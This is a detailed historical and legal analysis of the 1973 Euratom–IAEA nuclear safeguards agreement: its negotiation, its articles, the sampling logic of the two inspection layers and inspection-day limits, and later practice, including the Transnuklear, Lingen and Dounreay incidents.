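The CIA reported that the IAEA's staff had recently offered to accept "essentially" the Euratom position. The final text gave the IAEA more than that, since its inspectors would enter the plants, attend some of Euratom's inspections and test some of the material themselves. The CIA may have overstated the offer, or the staff may have found that they could not get it approved. The second explanation is plausible because the Board of Governors had to approve the agreement and had just approved the model, which required independent measurements.

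Sampling made the compromise technically credible. Euratom's inspectors would require samples from the operator, and the IAEA would take duplicates of some of them. Fischer described this as a "thin" layer of sampling on top of Euratom's "fatter" one. Suppose Euratom takes 100 samples and the IAEA picks ten at random to analyse. If 20 of the 100 reported results are false, the IAEA has about a 90 per cent chance of picking at least one of them. If only five are false, the chance falls to about 42 per cent. The thin layer would therefore usually catch widespread falsification with little work, but it could easily miss falsification on a small scale. It also fails if anyone can predict which samples the IAEA will choose, so Fischer insisted on purely random selection.

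Each side gave up something important. Euratom accepted outside inspectors and promised to tell them its inspection plans in advance. The IAEA agreed to spend fewer days in the plants, to let Euratom check the operators' reports first, and to rely on watching Euratom's inspectors wherever that was enough. To protect itself, the IAEA made the reduced estimates of inspection days conditional on Euratom keeping to specific undertakings. The agreement was much closer to Fisher's idea of an outside auditor than to the paper check that West German industry had wanted.

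The negotiators agreed on a text in July 1972. The Council approved it in September and the IAEA's Board shortly afterwards. By the time of the signing, Denmark and Ireland had joined the Community. Both had ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty years earlier and accepted ordinary agreements with the IAEA, which the new one would replace. They had no bargaining power of their own, but they gained the terms that the five had held out for.

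The ambassadors of the seven states signed the agreement in Brussels on 5 April 1973, with Commissioner Ralf Dahrendorf signing for Euratom and Eklund for the IAEA. Eklund said that it would give the treaty new momentum and influence other industrial countries. Reuters' newsreel report *United Nations Agreement on Peaceful Use of Atomic Energy Signed by E.E.C* (1973) described the IAEA's inspectors as mainly observers. This was roughly how Euratom's members wanted the public to see the arrangement, but it left out the IAEA's right to make its own measurements. Officials were still drafting the confidential attachments for individual plants, so much of the argument about inspection days was still to come. The five states did not ratify the treaty until 2 May 1975.

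### Did the five weaken safeguards for everyone?

The charge that Euratom's members weakened global safeguards is strongest for the model agreement, because that agreement applied far beyond Europe. Iraq had accepted such an agreement and still ran a secret weapons programme, which came to light in 1991. Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and colleagues (2010), in *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)*, found that some of the work took place at inspected sites, in buildings next to those the IAEA was visiting. They mainly blame the safeguards system, which largely confined inspectors to certain points in declared facilities and gave them little information about anything else in the country. West Germany had insisted in 1969 on confining inspectors to such points.

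The five states do not deserve all the blame, since Japan had asked for the same limit. The IAEA also had a right to special inspections, which might have let it go beyond that limit if it had grounds for suspicion. The new agreements covered all the nuclear material in a country, which the IAEA's older ones usually had not. Rosenthal and colleagues judge that the model has worked well as a deterrent for declared material.

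The IAEA could probably have held out for wider access within declared sites and still obtained the five ratifications, though perhaps a year or two later. Defenders of the bargain argue that the industrial states would not have accepted anything stricter. By 1973 the IAEA had negotiated 40 other agreements under the treaty, but this one alone would cover more than half of the important power plants. Their argument is convincing for West German industry and for Italy, which had resisted compulsory inspection since 1966. It is less convincing for the Benelux states, which had wanted the treaty from the start, and for Brandt, who needed better relations with Moscow and would have found it damaging to stay outside the treaty for good.

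Euratom's special terms did less harm than the general rule restricting IAEA inspectors to strategic points. In West Germany or Belgium, shorter IAEA visits supplemented regular inspections by Euratom, which had broader legal rights of access. Iraq had no second inspectorate, so the restriction left a gap in inspections there.

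## 1973: What the agreement and its Protocol say

The 1973 agreement has 98 articles, and its Protocol has 25 more. The Centre for International Law's *1973 Agreement between Belgium, Denmark, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands* (1973) reproduces both in full. The agreement's articles largely follow the IAEA's 1971 model and give the agency much the same rights as it has in other countries without nuclear weapons. The Protocol limits how the agency may use those rights in plants that Euratom already inspects. For each plant, a confidential facility attachment applies the general rules by setting agreed measuring points and a number of inspection days.

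### What the seven states accepted

In Article 1 the seven states accept safeguards on all nuclear material in all their peaceful nuclear activities, on their territory or under their control elsewhere. The "exclusive purpose" is to verify that none of it goes into nuclear weapons or other nuclear explosives. The states make this commitment themselves, so each government remains responsible for its own plants even though Euratom does most of the safeguards work.

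The word "peaceful" allows an exemption. The NPT forbids nuclear explosives but not other military uses, such as submarine reactors. Under Article 14, a state can take material out of safeguards for such a use if it promises not to use the material in explosives and agrees the arrangements with the IAEA. The agency learns how much material is involved but nothing classified about the military activity. The IAEA (1983) noted in a booklet on the aims and limits of its safeguards that no non-nuclear-weapon state in the treaty had used this exemption.

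Article 2 gives the IAEA the right and the obligation "to ensure that safeguards will be applied". This makes the agency responsible for the result without requiring it to carry out every check itself. The 1971 model agreement has the same wording, so it was not a concession to Euratom, but it suited an arrangement in which Euratom would do much of the checking.

The agreement sets lighter checks on transfers within the Community than on exports outside it. France belongs to the Community but is not one of "the States" in the agreement, so spent fuel that a German power company sends to a French reprocessing plant leaves the area the IAEA inspects. Euratom must notify the agency beforehand if the shipment exceeds one effective kilogram. The IAEA could send inspectors to check the fuel before it left if it were going to Japan, but Articles 71 and 93 rule out such a visit for transfers within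 the Community, so the agency must rely on routine inspections and paperwork. If the receiving plant is not under IAEA safeguards, Euratom must arrange for the recipient state to confirm the transfer within three months.

The agreement would not have exposed the *Scheersberg A* affair either. Article 34 obliges Euratom to tell the IAEA about yellowcake exported to non-nuclear-weapon states outside the agreement, but on paper the cargo that left Antwerp in 1968 was going from one member state to another.

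### "Independent measurements" and "due account"

Under Article 3, Euratom undertakes to cooperate with the IAEA to ascertain that nobody diverts material to weapons. The IAEA must apply its safeguards in a way that lets it verify the "findings of the Community's system of safeguards". It must include "independent measurements and observations" in its verification and take "due account" of how effective Euratom's system is.

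A government that wanted few IAEA inspectors in its plants could use this wording to support its case. The IAEA is to verify Euratom's findings, so the better Euratom's work is, the less the IAEA has to check. An "observation" can consist of watching a Euratom inspector weigh a can of plutonium, without touching any material. The IAEA must also take its measurements according to the agreement's procedures, which include the Protocol's many restrictions.

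The opposite reading is that the word "shall" makes independent measurements compulsory, and "due account" affects only how many the IAEA makes. The IAEA verifies Euratom's findings "in ascertaining that there has been no diversion", so it must determine whether material has been diverted, not merely assess Euratom's work. The evidence that Article 81 lists for judging Euratom's effectiveness includes how well Euratom's reports agree with the IAEA's independent verification, and the amount of material unaccounted for "as verified by the Agency". The IAEA therefore cannot give Euratom credit on these points until it has made some measurements of its own.

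The second reading is better. Article 74 allows the IAEA to measure any nuclear material under the agreement. Article 30, which follows the 1971 model, calls for a statement on unaccounted material that the IAEA could not support by checking records alone. But Article 3 does not specify how much measuring is enough, so Euratom and the IAEA had to settle that plant by plant.

In its agreement with Iran, an ordinary one, the IAEA also promises to make independent measurements and to take due account of the "technical effectiveness" of Iran's system. Euratom's agreement omits the word "technical", which probably lets Euratom claim credit for its institutions as well as its instruments. This reading fits Article 11 of the Protocol, which requires the IAEA to take account of inspections under the Community's "multinational system of safeguards".

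Iran also agrees to set up a system of accounting and control, which the IAEA then checks. Euratom already had such a system and agrees to help look for diversion of nuclear material, which makes it closer to a second inspectorate than to a national accounting office. The IAEA's 1983 booklet described Euratom's system more modestly, as "an infrastructure for IAEA safeguards".

### Who may inspect, and where

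Under Article 9 the IAEA needs the consent of both Euratom and the states before it appoints an inspector. It must give the person's name, nationality, grade and qualifications, and Euratom has thirty days to answer. Euratom may also object after the inspector has started work, and the IAEA must then propose someone else. This gave West Germany a way to keep out Soviet inspectors. If repeated refusals get in the way of inspections, the Director General can refer the matter to the Board of Governors, which may take "appropriate action". The article does not define that action, so a determined Euratom could delay inspections for some time.

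The agreement provides for three kinds of inspection.

| Kind | Purpose | Where inspectors may go | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ad hoc (Article 71) | To check the opening inventory, and later changes until the plant's attachment takes effect; to check material before export or after import | Wherever the opening inventory, or a visit to check it, indicates nuclear material; for exports and imports, the places named in the notification | One week; 24 hours for exports and imports |
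| Routine (Article 72) | To compare reports with plant records; to check the location, identity, quantity and composition of material; to look into possible causes of material unaccounted for | Agreed strategic points and the plant's records | 24 hours at plants handling plutonium or uranium enriched above 5 per cent; usually one week elsewhere |
| Special (Article 73) | To check a report of an unusual incident or loss; to act when the IAEA's other information is not adequate | Additional places or records, if Euratom agrees | As soon as possible after consulting Euratom |

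Until an attachment fixes the strategic points, IAEA inspectors can go wherever the opening inventory indicates nuclear material, so their routine access is widest at the start. This gave Euratom and the plant operators a reason to finish the attachments quickly.

Article 84 lets the IAEA make some randomly chosen routine inspections without notice. But the IAEA must take account of the plant's operating programme and, whenever practicable, tell Euratom and the state in general terms when to expect such visits. Under Article 10 of the Protocol, the two organisations also coordinate these inspections. An unannounced visit is therefore less likely to surprise Euratom than the plant's operator. Mildenstein, writing for the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency, reports that the two organisations still debate the IAEA's right to make such visits.

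Special inspections are the IAEA's strongest power on paper, since the IAEA itself decides whether its information is adequate. But it needs Euratom's agreement to go anywhere new. If Euratom refuses, the dispute can go to the Board or to arbitration, and in an urgent case the Board can demand immediate action. Mildenstein finds that member states vehemently resisted special inspections because the article is so broad, and that the IAEA has rarely used them.

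### What the Board can do

The Board's first power, under Article 18, is to call on Euratom or a state to take a particular step "without delay" if it decides that the step is "essential and urgent" for verification (IAEA, *The Text of the Agreement between Belgium, Denmark*, 1973). Euratom cannot put this off by starting a formal dispute. If an operator refused to open a plutonium store after a seal had broken, for example, the Board could demand access before any dispute was settled.

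Under Article 19, the Board can act if it finds that the IAEA "is not able to verify that there has been no diversion". It does not have to prove that material was diverted, because a state that hides material will usually also hide the evidence. The Board can report to the IAEA's members, the Security Council and the General Assembly, and impose the other penalties in the IAEA's Statute. It must first give Euratom or the state every reasonable opportunity to reassure the Board, and consider how much assurance the safeguards already applied have provided.

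Both articles apply to Euratom or a state "in so far as either Party is individually concerned". The phrase may partly address the French complaint that sanctions on the whole Community could hurt a country that had not signed.

Other disputes can go to five arbitrators. Euratom and the states together choose two, the IAEA chooses two, and those four elect the fifth as chairman. Article 22 excludes the IAEA Board's findings under Article 19, so Euratom cannot ask arbitrators to overturn a finding that the IAEA was unable to verify Euratom's material. Mildenstein notes that no dispute under any IAEA safeguards agreement has yet gone to arbitration.

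### How a report travels from the plant to Vienna

Suppose a Belgian fuel plant ships 20 kg of plutonium to a German one on 1 March. The Belgian operator records the shipment in its accounts, including the date, a description of the batch, and the material balance areas of origin and destination. The operator then reports to Euratom, a practice dating from the 1950s.

Euratom collects the reports from all operators, keeps central accounts and checks the figures, including whether the two plants' reports match. Under Article 7 of the Protocol, Euratom sends the IAEA a monthly report of all such changes. These reports come with short notes explaining the changes and describing the plant's coming programme, in particular its next physical inventory.

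After each physical inventory, Euratom sends the IAEA a list of every batch on hand and a material balance that ends with the amount unaccounted for. Article 68 requires a special report "without delay" if Euratom believes that the amount of material lost may exceed an agreed limit, or if a change in the containment has made unauthorised removal possible.

The IAEA uses the reports to keep its own inventory for the seven states. It can ask Euratom to explain any entry, and twice a year it sends Euratom a statement of what the books for each material balance area should show. The operator does not report directly to the IAEA.

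The IAEA benefits from Euratom's role as intermediary because it receives figures that trained staff have already checked and put into a common form. But Euratom could also alter a figure. If it changed the 20 kg to 18 kg, an IAEA inspector could discover the change by comparing the report with the Belgian plant's records, as Article 72 allows. If the operator and Euratom had agreed on the false figure, the records would match the report and only a measurement could expose it.

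The reports also arrive too late for the IAEA to rely on them alone to detect a theft of plutonium. Under the 1971 model, a state has thirty days after the end of the month in which a change occurs to report it, so the IAEA might not learn of a 1 March shipment until 30 April. Euratom's deadlines are in confidential supplements to the agreement, which may allow it more time or less. In either case, the IAEA needs inspectors or cameras in the plant to meet its one-month target for detecting a theft of fresh plutonium.

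### How the two organisations carry out an inspection

Planning starts with information about the plant's design, which Euratom gathers with an agreed questionnaire and examines together with the IAEA. The two organisations decide where the material balance areas begin and end and which strategic points the inspectors will use. Euratom proposes the inspection methods and the number of inspection days, but both organisations write the facility attachment.

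The IAEA therefore cannot impose an attachment that Euratom rejects. If the two fail to agree, Article 40 still allows the IAEA to apply the agreement's general procedures to the material in the opening inventory. Neither organisation has a complete veto, though without an attachment the IAEA would lack many of the practical details.

Euratom draws up the general schedule of its inspections "in co-operation with the Agency". Before each visit, it tells the IAEA the number, type and contents of the items its inspectors expect to check. The IAEA uses this statement to decide whether its sampling plan requires its own inspectors to attend. Euratom gets the information from the plant operator, so a false declaration by the operator would end up in the IAEA's plan too.

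Article 14 of the Protocol requires IAEA inspections to take place at the same time as Euratom's, but the agency attends only "certain" Euratom inspections. At a power reactor, the inspectors might check that the seal on the reactor vessel was intact and count the fuel assemblies in the pond. In a plutonium plant, they would weigh containers, compare labels with the accounts and take samples. IAEA inspectors may not operate the plant or give orders to its staff, so they have to ask if they want a container moved.

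After an inspection that IAEA inspectors attended, Euratom sends the IAEA its working papers. For all other inspections it has to send only its inspection reports, so the IAEA would learn Euratom's conclusions but might not see the individual readings behind them. The IAEA in turn gives Euratom its own results and conclusions.

### When the IAEA may rely on watching Euratom

Article 14(b) of the Protocol is the clearest limit on the IAEA's independence. Whenever the agency can achieve the purposes of a routine inspection by observing Euratom's inspectors, it must do so. It may do more in two situations:

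- The two organisations foresaw the need and wrote the extra activity into the supplementary arrangements.
- The need was unforeseeable, IAEA inspectors on the spot find the extra activity "essential and urgent", and they could not otherwise achieve the purpose of the inspection.

An IAEA inspector might watch a Euratom inspector check plutonium cans with a neutron detector. If the detector gives normal readings and the IAEA inspector has seen it calibrated, watching may be enough. If the detector fails halfway through, or a seal turns out to be damaged, the IAEA inspector can decide to take separate measurements without Euratom's permission.

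If the IAEA knows in advance that it wants to use its own detector at a certain plant, it has to get this into the written arrangements. An inspector who brings the detector without such an arrangement cannot easily claim that the need was unforeseeable. The agency therefore has to secure agreement to its measurements during the planning, when Euratom can still argue that observation would be enough.

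Observation works well against carelessness but less well against deception prepared in advance. A trained observer can see whether Euratom's inspectors chose the right cans, whether they followed the procedure and what the instrument displayed. Article 75 also lets the IAEA watch how samples are taken and analysed, and obtain duplicates. But an observer who has not tested the instrument cannot tell whether someone has tampered with it.

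### How many days the IAEA may spend in a plant

Article 80 repeats the 1971 model's ceilings on routine inspection. A plutonium plant with 400 effective kilograms may therefore receive up to 30 × √400 = 600 inspector-days a year, or two of the agreement's "man-years". The ceiling never falls below 450 days, which is the limit for any such plant with up to 225 effective kilograms, so smaller plants may receive more inspection relative to their size.

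The ceiling for fuel plants that handle only low-enriched uranium is 100 days plus 0.4 days for each effective kilogram. To convert uranium enriched to 1 per cent or more into effective kilograms, inspectors multiply its weight by the square of its enrichment, written as a fraction. A plant that produces 400 tonnes of 4 per cent enriched uranium a year has 400,000 × 0.04² = 640 effective kilograms, which gives a ceiling of 356 days. Squaring the enrichment makes material that is far from bomb grade count for much less. Places with no more than five effective kilograms may receive at most one routine inspection a year.

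Within these ceilings, Article 78 requires the IAEA to keep routine inspections to the minimum needed for effective safeguards, and the Protocol adds a second, usually lower limit. According to Fischer, the two organisations were to use agreed rules to estimate in advance how many days each would spend at a plant. Under normal conditions, these estimates become the actual maximum for that plant.

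Under Article 13 of the Protocol, the reduced limit on IAEA inspection days applies only while Euratom continues to send its reports, keep its information on the plant valid, coordinate its inspections with the IAEA and contribute its own share of inspection days. If Euratom halved its inspections at a plant, the IAEA would have grounds to ask for more days, up to the ceiling in Article 80. This is probably the best protection the IAEA obtained, because Euratom cannot use its own system to keep the agency's days low and then let that system decline.

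The reduced effort could still be large at the most sensitive plants. *Safeguards in the European Union*, by the IAEA officials Thorstensen and Chitumbo, reports that the agency once needed 650 and 400 inspector-days a year at two plants making fuel from plutonium and uranium. The formula would allow 650 days only if a plant had about 470 effective kilograms. The two officials thought these totals were more inspection than such plants required, so the Protocol had not left the IAEA with too few days there.

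### Two layers of sampling: an illustration

To see how much the IAEA's smaller samples gain from Euratom's larger ones, suppose a store has 1,000 containers and the operator has replaced the nuclear material in 50 of them with something else.

Euratom's inspectors pick containers at random and measure them. The chance that the first is genuine is 950 in 1,000. If it is, the chance that the second is also genuine is 949 in 999, and so on. After 58 containers, the chance of having picked only genuine ones is just under 5 per cent, so Euratom must measure about 58 to have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of the 50 that are not genuine.

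The IAEA then has to decide whether it can believe Euratom's 58 results. Suppose 20 of them are false. The IAEA picks ten of the 58 at random and measures them again. The chance that all ten come from the 38 true results is

38/58 × 37/57 × 36/56 × … × 29/49 ≈ 0.009

which is less than 1 per cent. The IAEA would therefore catch at least one false result with about 99 per cent probability.

If the IAEA ignored Euratom and measured ten containers chosen from the whole store, it would have only about a 40 per cent chance of finding one of the 50. It would have to measure about 58 itself to do as well as Euratom. If Euratom is honest, the IAEA can instead test Euratom's results and benefit from 58 measurements while making only ten.

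The figure of 20 false results, however, makes detection easier for the IAEA. It would fit an inspectorate that had invented many of its readings. Officials who only wanted to cover up for the operator would need to change about three results, because on average only about three of Euratom's 58 containers would be among the falsified ones. Ten repeat measurements would have about a 44 per cent chance of catching at least one of these. To reach 95 per cent, the IAEA would have to repeat 36 of the 58 measurements, which would no longer be a light check on Euratom's work.

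Repeated inspections would raise the IAEA's chance of detecting the cover-up, to about 90 per cent over four inspections if each had a fresh random sample and three altered results. But four inspections may take many months, and for plutonium the agency wants an answer within about a month.

The calculation also assumes that several things go right:

- **The choice is random.** The Protocol requires the two organisations to agree on methods of random selection in advance. It also normally has the IAEA take its samples from the same randomly selected batches as Euratom, so a biased first selection would spoil both layers.
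- **The duplicates are honest.** If the IAEA tests a duplicate sample, it must really come from the container on the label. Inspectors therefore need to see the operator take the sample, and to control it until it reaches the laboratory.
- **The IAEA uses its own instruments.** A rigged detector would deceive Euratom and the IAEA alike. Article 75 allows the agency to bring its own equipment, but it can install equipment permanently only if the written arrangements provide for it.

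Even if all this holds, neither layer can find undeclared material. Both organisations choose containers from a list that the operator has declared, so they cannot select one that is not on it. Mildenstein concludes that the agreement does not provide for checking that undeclared material or activities are absent. Yet Article 1 covers all material in peaceful use, declared or not, so the IAEA's duty was wider than its ordinary means of carrying it out.

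### The Liaison Committee

Article 25 of the Protocol sets up a committee of Euratom and IAEA officials, which must meet at least once a year to review how well the two inspectorates coordinate and whether the estimates of inspection days are still right. Lower-level officials meet in between to deal with individual plants. If a fuel plant doubles its output, for example, they can discuss how many more inspection days it needs.

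The committee must also meet as soon as possible if the IAEA believes that Euratom has not met the conditions for reduced inspection. It can propose a change in the number of days but cannot impose one. The agreement still allows urgent action in the meantime, so the IAEA does not have to wait for a meeting if plutonium may be missing.

Article 23 of the Protocol gives Euratom considerable influence over stocktaking. If either side considers extra work on a physical inventory essential, the committee must discuss it and both sides must agree before it goes ahead. This is reasonable for routine planning, since a physical inventory can interrupt production, but it would be a problem if the IAEA wanted an extra inventory because it suspected Euratom of concealing something.

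The committee matters partly because the agreement is hard to change. An amendment needs the consent of the IAEA, Euratom and every state party. But under Article 39 the two organisations can revise the supplementary arrangements by themselves, so officials can change much of what happens in the plants without amending the agreement.

### How independent is the IAEA's conclusion?

The usual standard, as Nilsson (1996) stated it in the agency's bulletin, is that the IAEA must reach its conclusions independently of plant operators and member states. Euratom is neither an operator nor a state, but its members own or regulate the plants. IAEA Director General Hans Blix applied a similar standard to Euratom in 1992, when the two organisations were revising their working methods. According to Thorstensen and Chitumbo, he told the Board that the agency's members would not accept arrangements "tantamount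 to a delegation of our safeguards tasks to our partners".

The 1973 agreement meets this standard on the final decision. The IAEA writes its own statement on each material balance area without needing Euratom's approval. The Board can declare that the agency could not verify the material even if Euratom is satisfied that nothing is wrong.

The evidence behind the IAEA's conclusion is less independent than the conclusion itself. Euratom supplies the accounts, leads the scheduling and helps choose the measuring points, and the IAEA must observe Euratom's inspectors rather than inspect for itself whenever observation is enough. The IAEA's own measurements are the main protection against a mistake or a lie that affects both Euratom's accounts and its inspections.

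As with Euratom's own safeguards, how much this matters depends on who is cheating. Against an operator or a single government, the IAEA benefits from Euratom's large and experienced inspectorate, and the arrangement may be stronger than an ordinary agreement, in which the agency checks figures from the state it is inspecting. The arrangement is most vulnerable if a few Euratom officials help a government hide a diversion and change only the results that would reveal it, as the Soviet government feared in 1967.

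Article 6 forbids the IAEA to pass what it learns to other states, apart from what the Board needs to know. The IAEA may publish even summarised information on nuclear material only if the Board decides to and the states concerned or Euratom agree. The rule protects commercial secrets, as West Germany had insisted, but it also means that outsiders, including other governments, cannot normally find out how much the IAEA measured for itself at a particular plant and how much it only watched.

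## 1973–2026: Two inspectorates in the same plants

The 1973 agreement took effect only on 21 February 1977, and for the next fifteen years Euratom and the IAEA often sent similar numbers of inspectors to the same plants. In 1992 they agreed to divide the tasks, which helped cut the IAEA's inspection effort by more than half. Since 2004 an Additional Protocol has let the IAEA look for undeclared nuclear activity, which Euratom does not routinely do. The two organisations still disagree about how much the IAEA may do on its own.

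### Nearly four years of waiting

Before the agreement could take effect, the seven states had to approve it, in many cases by a vote in parliament. Euratom also had to replace its 1959 regulations, which did not provide for the agreement's procedures. The new regulation applied from January 1977, and the agreement took effect a few weeks later, as the IAEA's *Texto del Acuerdo concertado entre Bélgica, Dinamarca, Irlanda, Italia, Luxemburgo, Países Bajos* (1977) records.

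On 16 May 1975, two weeks after the five states ratified the NPT, France told its partners that it was prepared to negotiate an agreement with the IAEA, according to the European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(1977)519* (1977). France would start negotiating once Britain had signed a similar agreement and Euratom had changed its regulations. Britain signed in September 1976. The British and French offers were voluntary and partly met West Germany's old complaint about unequal burdens, although in France the IAEA inspects only selected civil plants.

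*Commission Regulation (Euratom) No 3227/76* (1976) gave operators 15 days after the end of each month to report changes in their stocks. Under the deadlines in the IAEA's 1971 model agreement, this would leave the European Commission about two weeks to check the figures before sending them to the IAEA. Operators also had to give 40 days' notice of a stocktaking and describe a new plant 45 days before its first nuclear material arrived.

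For each plant, the Commission now issued "particular safeguard provisions", which bound the operator and set the material balance areas, measuring points and records to keep. The Commission consulted the operator and the government concerned but could decide alone, whereas a facility attachment needed the IAEA's agreement.

### Observation or joint team

Euratom and the IAEA argued for years about how to inspect individual plants. The European Commission's *Draft Council Decision Approving the "Subsidiary Arrangements"* (1979) mentions "lengthy and difficult discussions" that had ended in "delicate compromises". The general rules for calculating inspection days dated from 1971–72 and by 1979 no longer matched what inspectors did, but the Commission did not want to update them in case that reopened the compromises. Instead, it drafted separate rules for the British agreement, designed to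 produce the same results in practice.

Under the compromise, IAEA inspectors observed Euratom's inspectors at plants with natural, depleted or low-enriched uranium. Joint teams inspected enrichment plants, reprocessing plants and plants with significant amounts of plutonium or highly enriched uranium. The Council of Ministers approved the joint teams in September 1977, seven months after the agreement took effect.

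A joint team had no leader, and its members divided the tasks among themselves. Jobs that needed two people were done by one from each organisation, while any member could do a job that needed only one. The team kept a common set of working papers and gave both organisations identical copies of the data, so that each could reach its own conclusion. It planned its sampling jointly, but either organisation could have samples analysed separately. Requests to the plant's staff normally went through the Euratom inspector. The team was supposed to use a single seal that both organisations trusted, but until they agreed on one, each could attach its own.

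The European Commission attached worked examples to the British rules, showing how many days a year each organisation expected to spend at typical plants. These suggest the arrangement was less economical than it looks on paper.

| Type of plant | Euratom days | IAEA days |
|---|---|---|
| Graphite-moderated power station | 50 | 48 |
| Fast breeder reactor with 1,000 kg of plutonium | 50 | 45 |
| Fuel store for such a reactor | 300 | 300 |
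| Plant making 300 kg of plutonium a year into mixed-oxide fuel | 530 | 500 |
| Plant reprocessing 1,000 kg of plutonium a year | 670 | 630 |

Mixed-oxide (MOX) fuel is a blend of plutonium and uranium oxides. For a MOX plant with 300 kg of plutonium, the ceiling on IAEA inspection is 30 × √300, or about 520 days a year. The example gives the IAEA 500 days. The Protocol was supposed to let the IAEA inspect less because Euratom was already inspecting, but at this plant the reduction would have been about 4 per cent.

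In the reprocessing example, inspectors would measure the dissolved fuel about 350 times a year as it entered the process, and the plan gave each organisation 350 days for this. The rules allowed a single inspector to do a job that needed only one, but the plan still included days for two.

### Why the savings never came

The observation arrangement failed because watching an inspection takes about as long as carrying one out. According to Mildenstein's study for the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency, the IAEA sent as many inspectors as Euratom to follow what Euratom's inspectors did. The IAEA spent 450 inspection days a year at one plant making low-enriched fuel, although this material would need much more enrichment before anyone could use it in a bomb.

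The two inspectorates also duplicated laboratory work. Thorstensen and Chitumbo, the IAEA officials who described the system in 1995, report that the agency took more than 300 samples in the Euratom states in 1990. They assume that Euratom took at least as many, and estimate that half the total would have been enough. The two organisations were also developing separate video surveillance systems. Fuel fabrication plants accounted for 60 per cent of the inspection effort under the agreement.

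In 1991 the two organisations jointly reviewed the arrangements. According to a 1997 Euratom paper, *How Euratom Evaluates Five Years New Partnership Approach*, they found that the system was "unreasonably inspector-intensive", went far beyond what the IAEA did elsewhere and wasted the agency's resources. Officials on both sides therefore accepted that the 1973 agreement had not produced the promised savings.

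Another Commission paper, *The role of regional systems in international non-proliferation safeguards*, blamed the IAEA's policy of treating all states alike. It estimated that in 1990 the agency spent about 80 per cent of its safeguards resources in places where diversion was unlikely or out of the question. This imbalance arose because inspection effort followed the amount of nuclear material, and Western Europe had a lot of it. But the IAEA could not easily reduce inspections in a country because it seemed trustworthy. Someone would have had to decide which countries to trust, and the IAEA had not detected Iraq's weapons programme until 1991.

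Some duplication was worth paying for, because separate IAEA measurements guarded against collusion between a government and Euratom officials. But the two organisations were also paying for their inspectors to copy the same reading from the same instrument, which added much less.

### Transnuklear and the waste drums

Transnuklear was a West German company that transported nuclear fuel and handled radioactive waste. It held the country's only licence to carry plutonium. In April 1987 its main owner, Nukem, told prosecutors that it had found evidence of bribery. While the inquiries were still going on, the Canadian group Science for Peace put the illicit payments at about $11.6 million.

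The affair became a nuclear one that December, when prosecutors announced that Transnuklear had illegally brought drums of waste into West Germany from the Belgian research centre at Mol. By mid-January 1988 they had counted 2,438. The drums were meant for low-level waste, but some contained plutonium. The government of Hesse, where Nukem was based, then said it had leads suggesting that the company had sent weapons-grade uranium to Pakistan or Libya. The main source, the editor of an energy newsletter, had no documents to prove this and did not think his leads justified the official investigation that followed. IAEA and Commission officials denied that any material had been diverted.

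Wilhelm Gmelin, the head of Euratom's safeguards, told a parliamentary inquiry in Bonn that the drums contained about 200 milligrams of added plutonium, too diluted for anyone to recover. That is one forty-thousandth of the IAEA's significant quantity. He also said that low-level waste was not Euratom's responsibility, and the IAEA's safeguards chief, Jon Jennekens, said the same for his agency.

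Gmelin's first answer is convincing about the plutonium that investigators found. The second is worrying, because it means both inspectorates relied on a label. According to Science for Peace, audits showed that between 1982 and 1985 Nukem stored drums of supposed low-level waste containing enough uranium-235 to count as nuclear fuel. The company then mixed in depleted uranium so that Mol would accept the drums, and did not tell the regulators. Nobody proved that this route had supplied a weapons programme, but for several years nuclear material left the accounts as waste and neither inspectorate noticed. The company and the prosecutors exposed the affair.

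Science for Peace went further and argued that the European industry could not verify where all its weapons-grade material was. It relied partly on testimony from a former IAEA official that safeguards might miss a significant diversion in 5 to 10 per cent of cases. A sampling plan with a 90 or 95 per cent chance of detection implies roughly that miss rate, so the figure is a reason for caution but not evidence that any material was missing.

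Euratom imposed no formal sanctions before 1990, although it had found violations. Gmelin also told the inquiry of three cases in which holders of nuclear material had broken the rule on declared use, according to Hansard (1988), the record of the British Parliament. A minister told Parliament that none of the three involved material in Britain. Euratom dealt with these cases without a formal penalty, so the lack of sanctions is partly a result of how it handled offenders.

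### Eight sanctions

Between 1990 and 2006 the Commission imposed eight sanctions on operators. Mildenstein lists four in Britain, two in Spain, and one each in France and West Germany. Seven were warnings, two of which the Commission never published. It imposed the most severe sanction on Advanced Nuclear Fuels, an American-owned company that made reactor fuel at Lingen, near the Dutch border. *Commission Decision of 1 August 1990* (1990) describes what happened.

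On 8 May 1990 workers at Lingen moved a pallet to take out a box of uranium pellets. They then left it outside by mistake, next to the store for empty containers, and forgot about it. Three boxes of low-enriched uranium, weighing about 147 kg in all, were still on the pallet.

On 11 May another employee was preparing a shipment of 72 empty containers for the parent company in Richland, Washington. The employee saw radioactivity labels on the forgotten containers, assumed from their location that they were empty, and replaced the labels with labels for empty containers. An ordinary freight lorry took them to Luxembourg airport. They flew to Seattle the next day and reached Richland on 15 May. A routine radiation check there showed that they were not empty. The seals on the boxes were intact. Lingen informed Euratom's inspectors on 16 May.

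The Commission accepted that this was an accident. But the company had exported nuclear material without giving notice or recording it, and the Commission thought a warning would be too mild. It put the plant under outside administration from 21 August to 21 December, according to the European Court of Justice. The administrators could read any document and give orders to managers and staff, though only on safeguards. The company went to court, and Mildenstein reads the 1993 judgment as confirming that the Commission may punish past breaches as well as continuing ones.

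The boxes held only about 5 kg of uranium-235, which was far from bomb grade. More importantly, neither inspectorate found the error, although Lingen was subject to both and one German plant of the same type was then receiving 450 IAEA inspection days a year. Inspectors who compare records with stocks cannot see a pallet leave between visits. At the next stocktaking in early July, about eight weeks after the lorry left, they would probably have noticed that the three boxes were missing. The IAEA allows itself a year to detect missing low-enriched uranium, so that would have been soon enough, but it would have been a month too late for plutonium.

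Euratom's inspectors did better at Dounreay, a British nuclear site on the north coast of Scotland. In March 1991 they told the operator that a plant recovering uranium from scrap was moving material without recording it. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 4 March 1992* (1992) reports that the unrecorded movements continued after modifications in August. A stocktaking in November found an unacceptably large amount of material unaccounted for, and the operator shut the plant.

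The decision does not give a figure, but the campaign group NENIG put the gap at 13.9 kg of highly enriched uranium, at most just over half a significant quantity. It also reported an admission that 3 kg had gone into the North Sea. Most of the gap disappeared after the operator washed out the plant and measured again. The Commission found no sign of diversion and issued a warning. NENIG complained in *Dounreay's 'lost' Uranium* (1992) that this was the least the Commission could do. That was true, but the plant was already closed, and the operator had to report on its repairs before normal work could resume.

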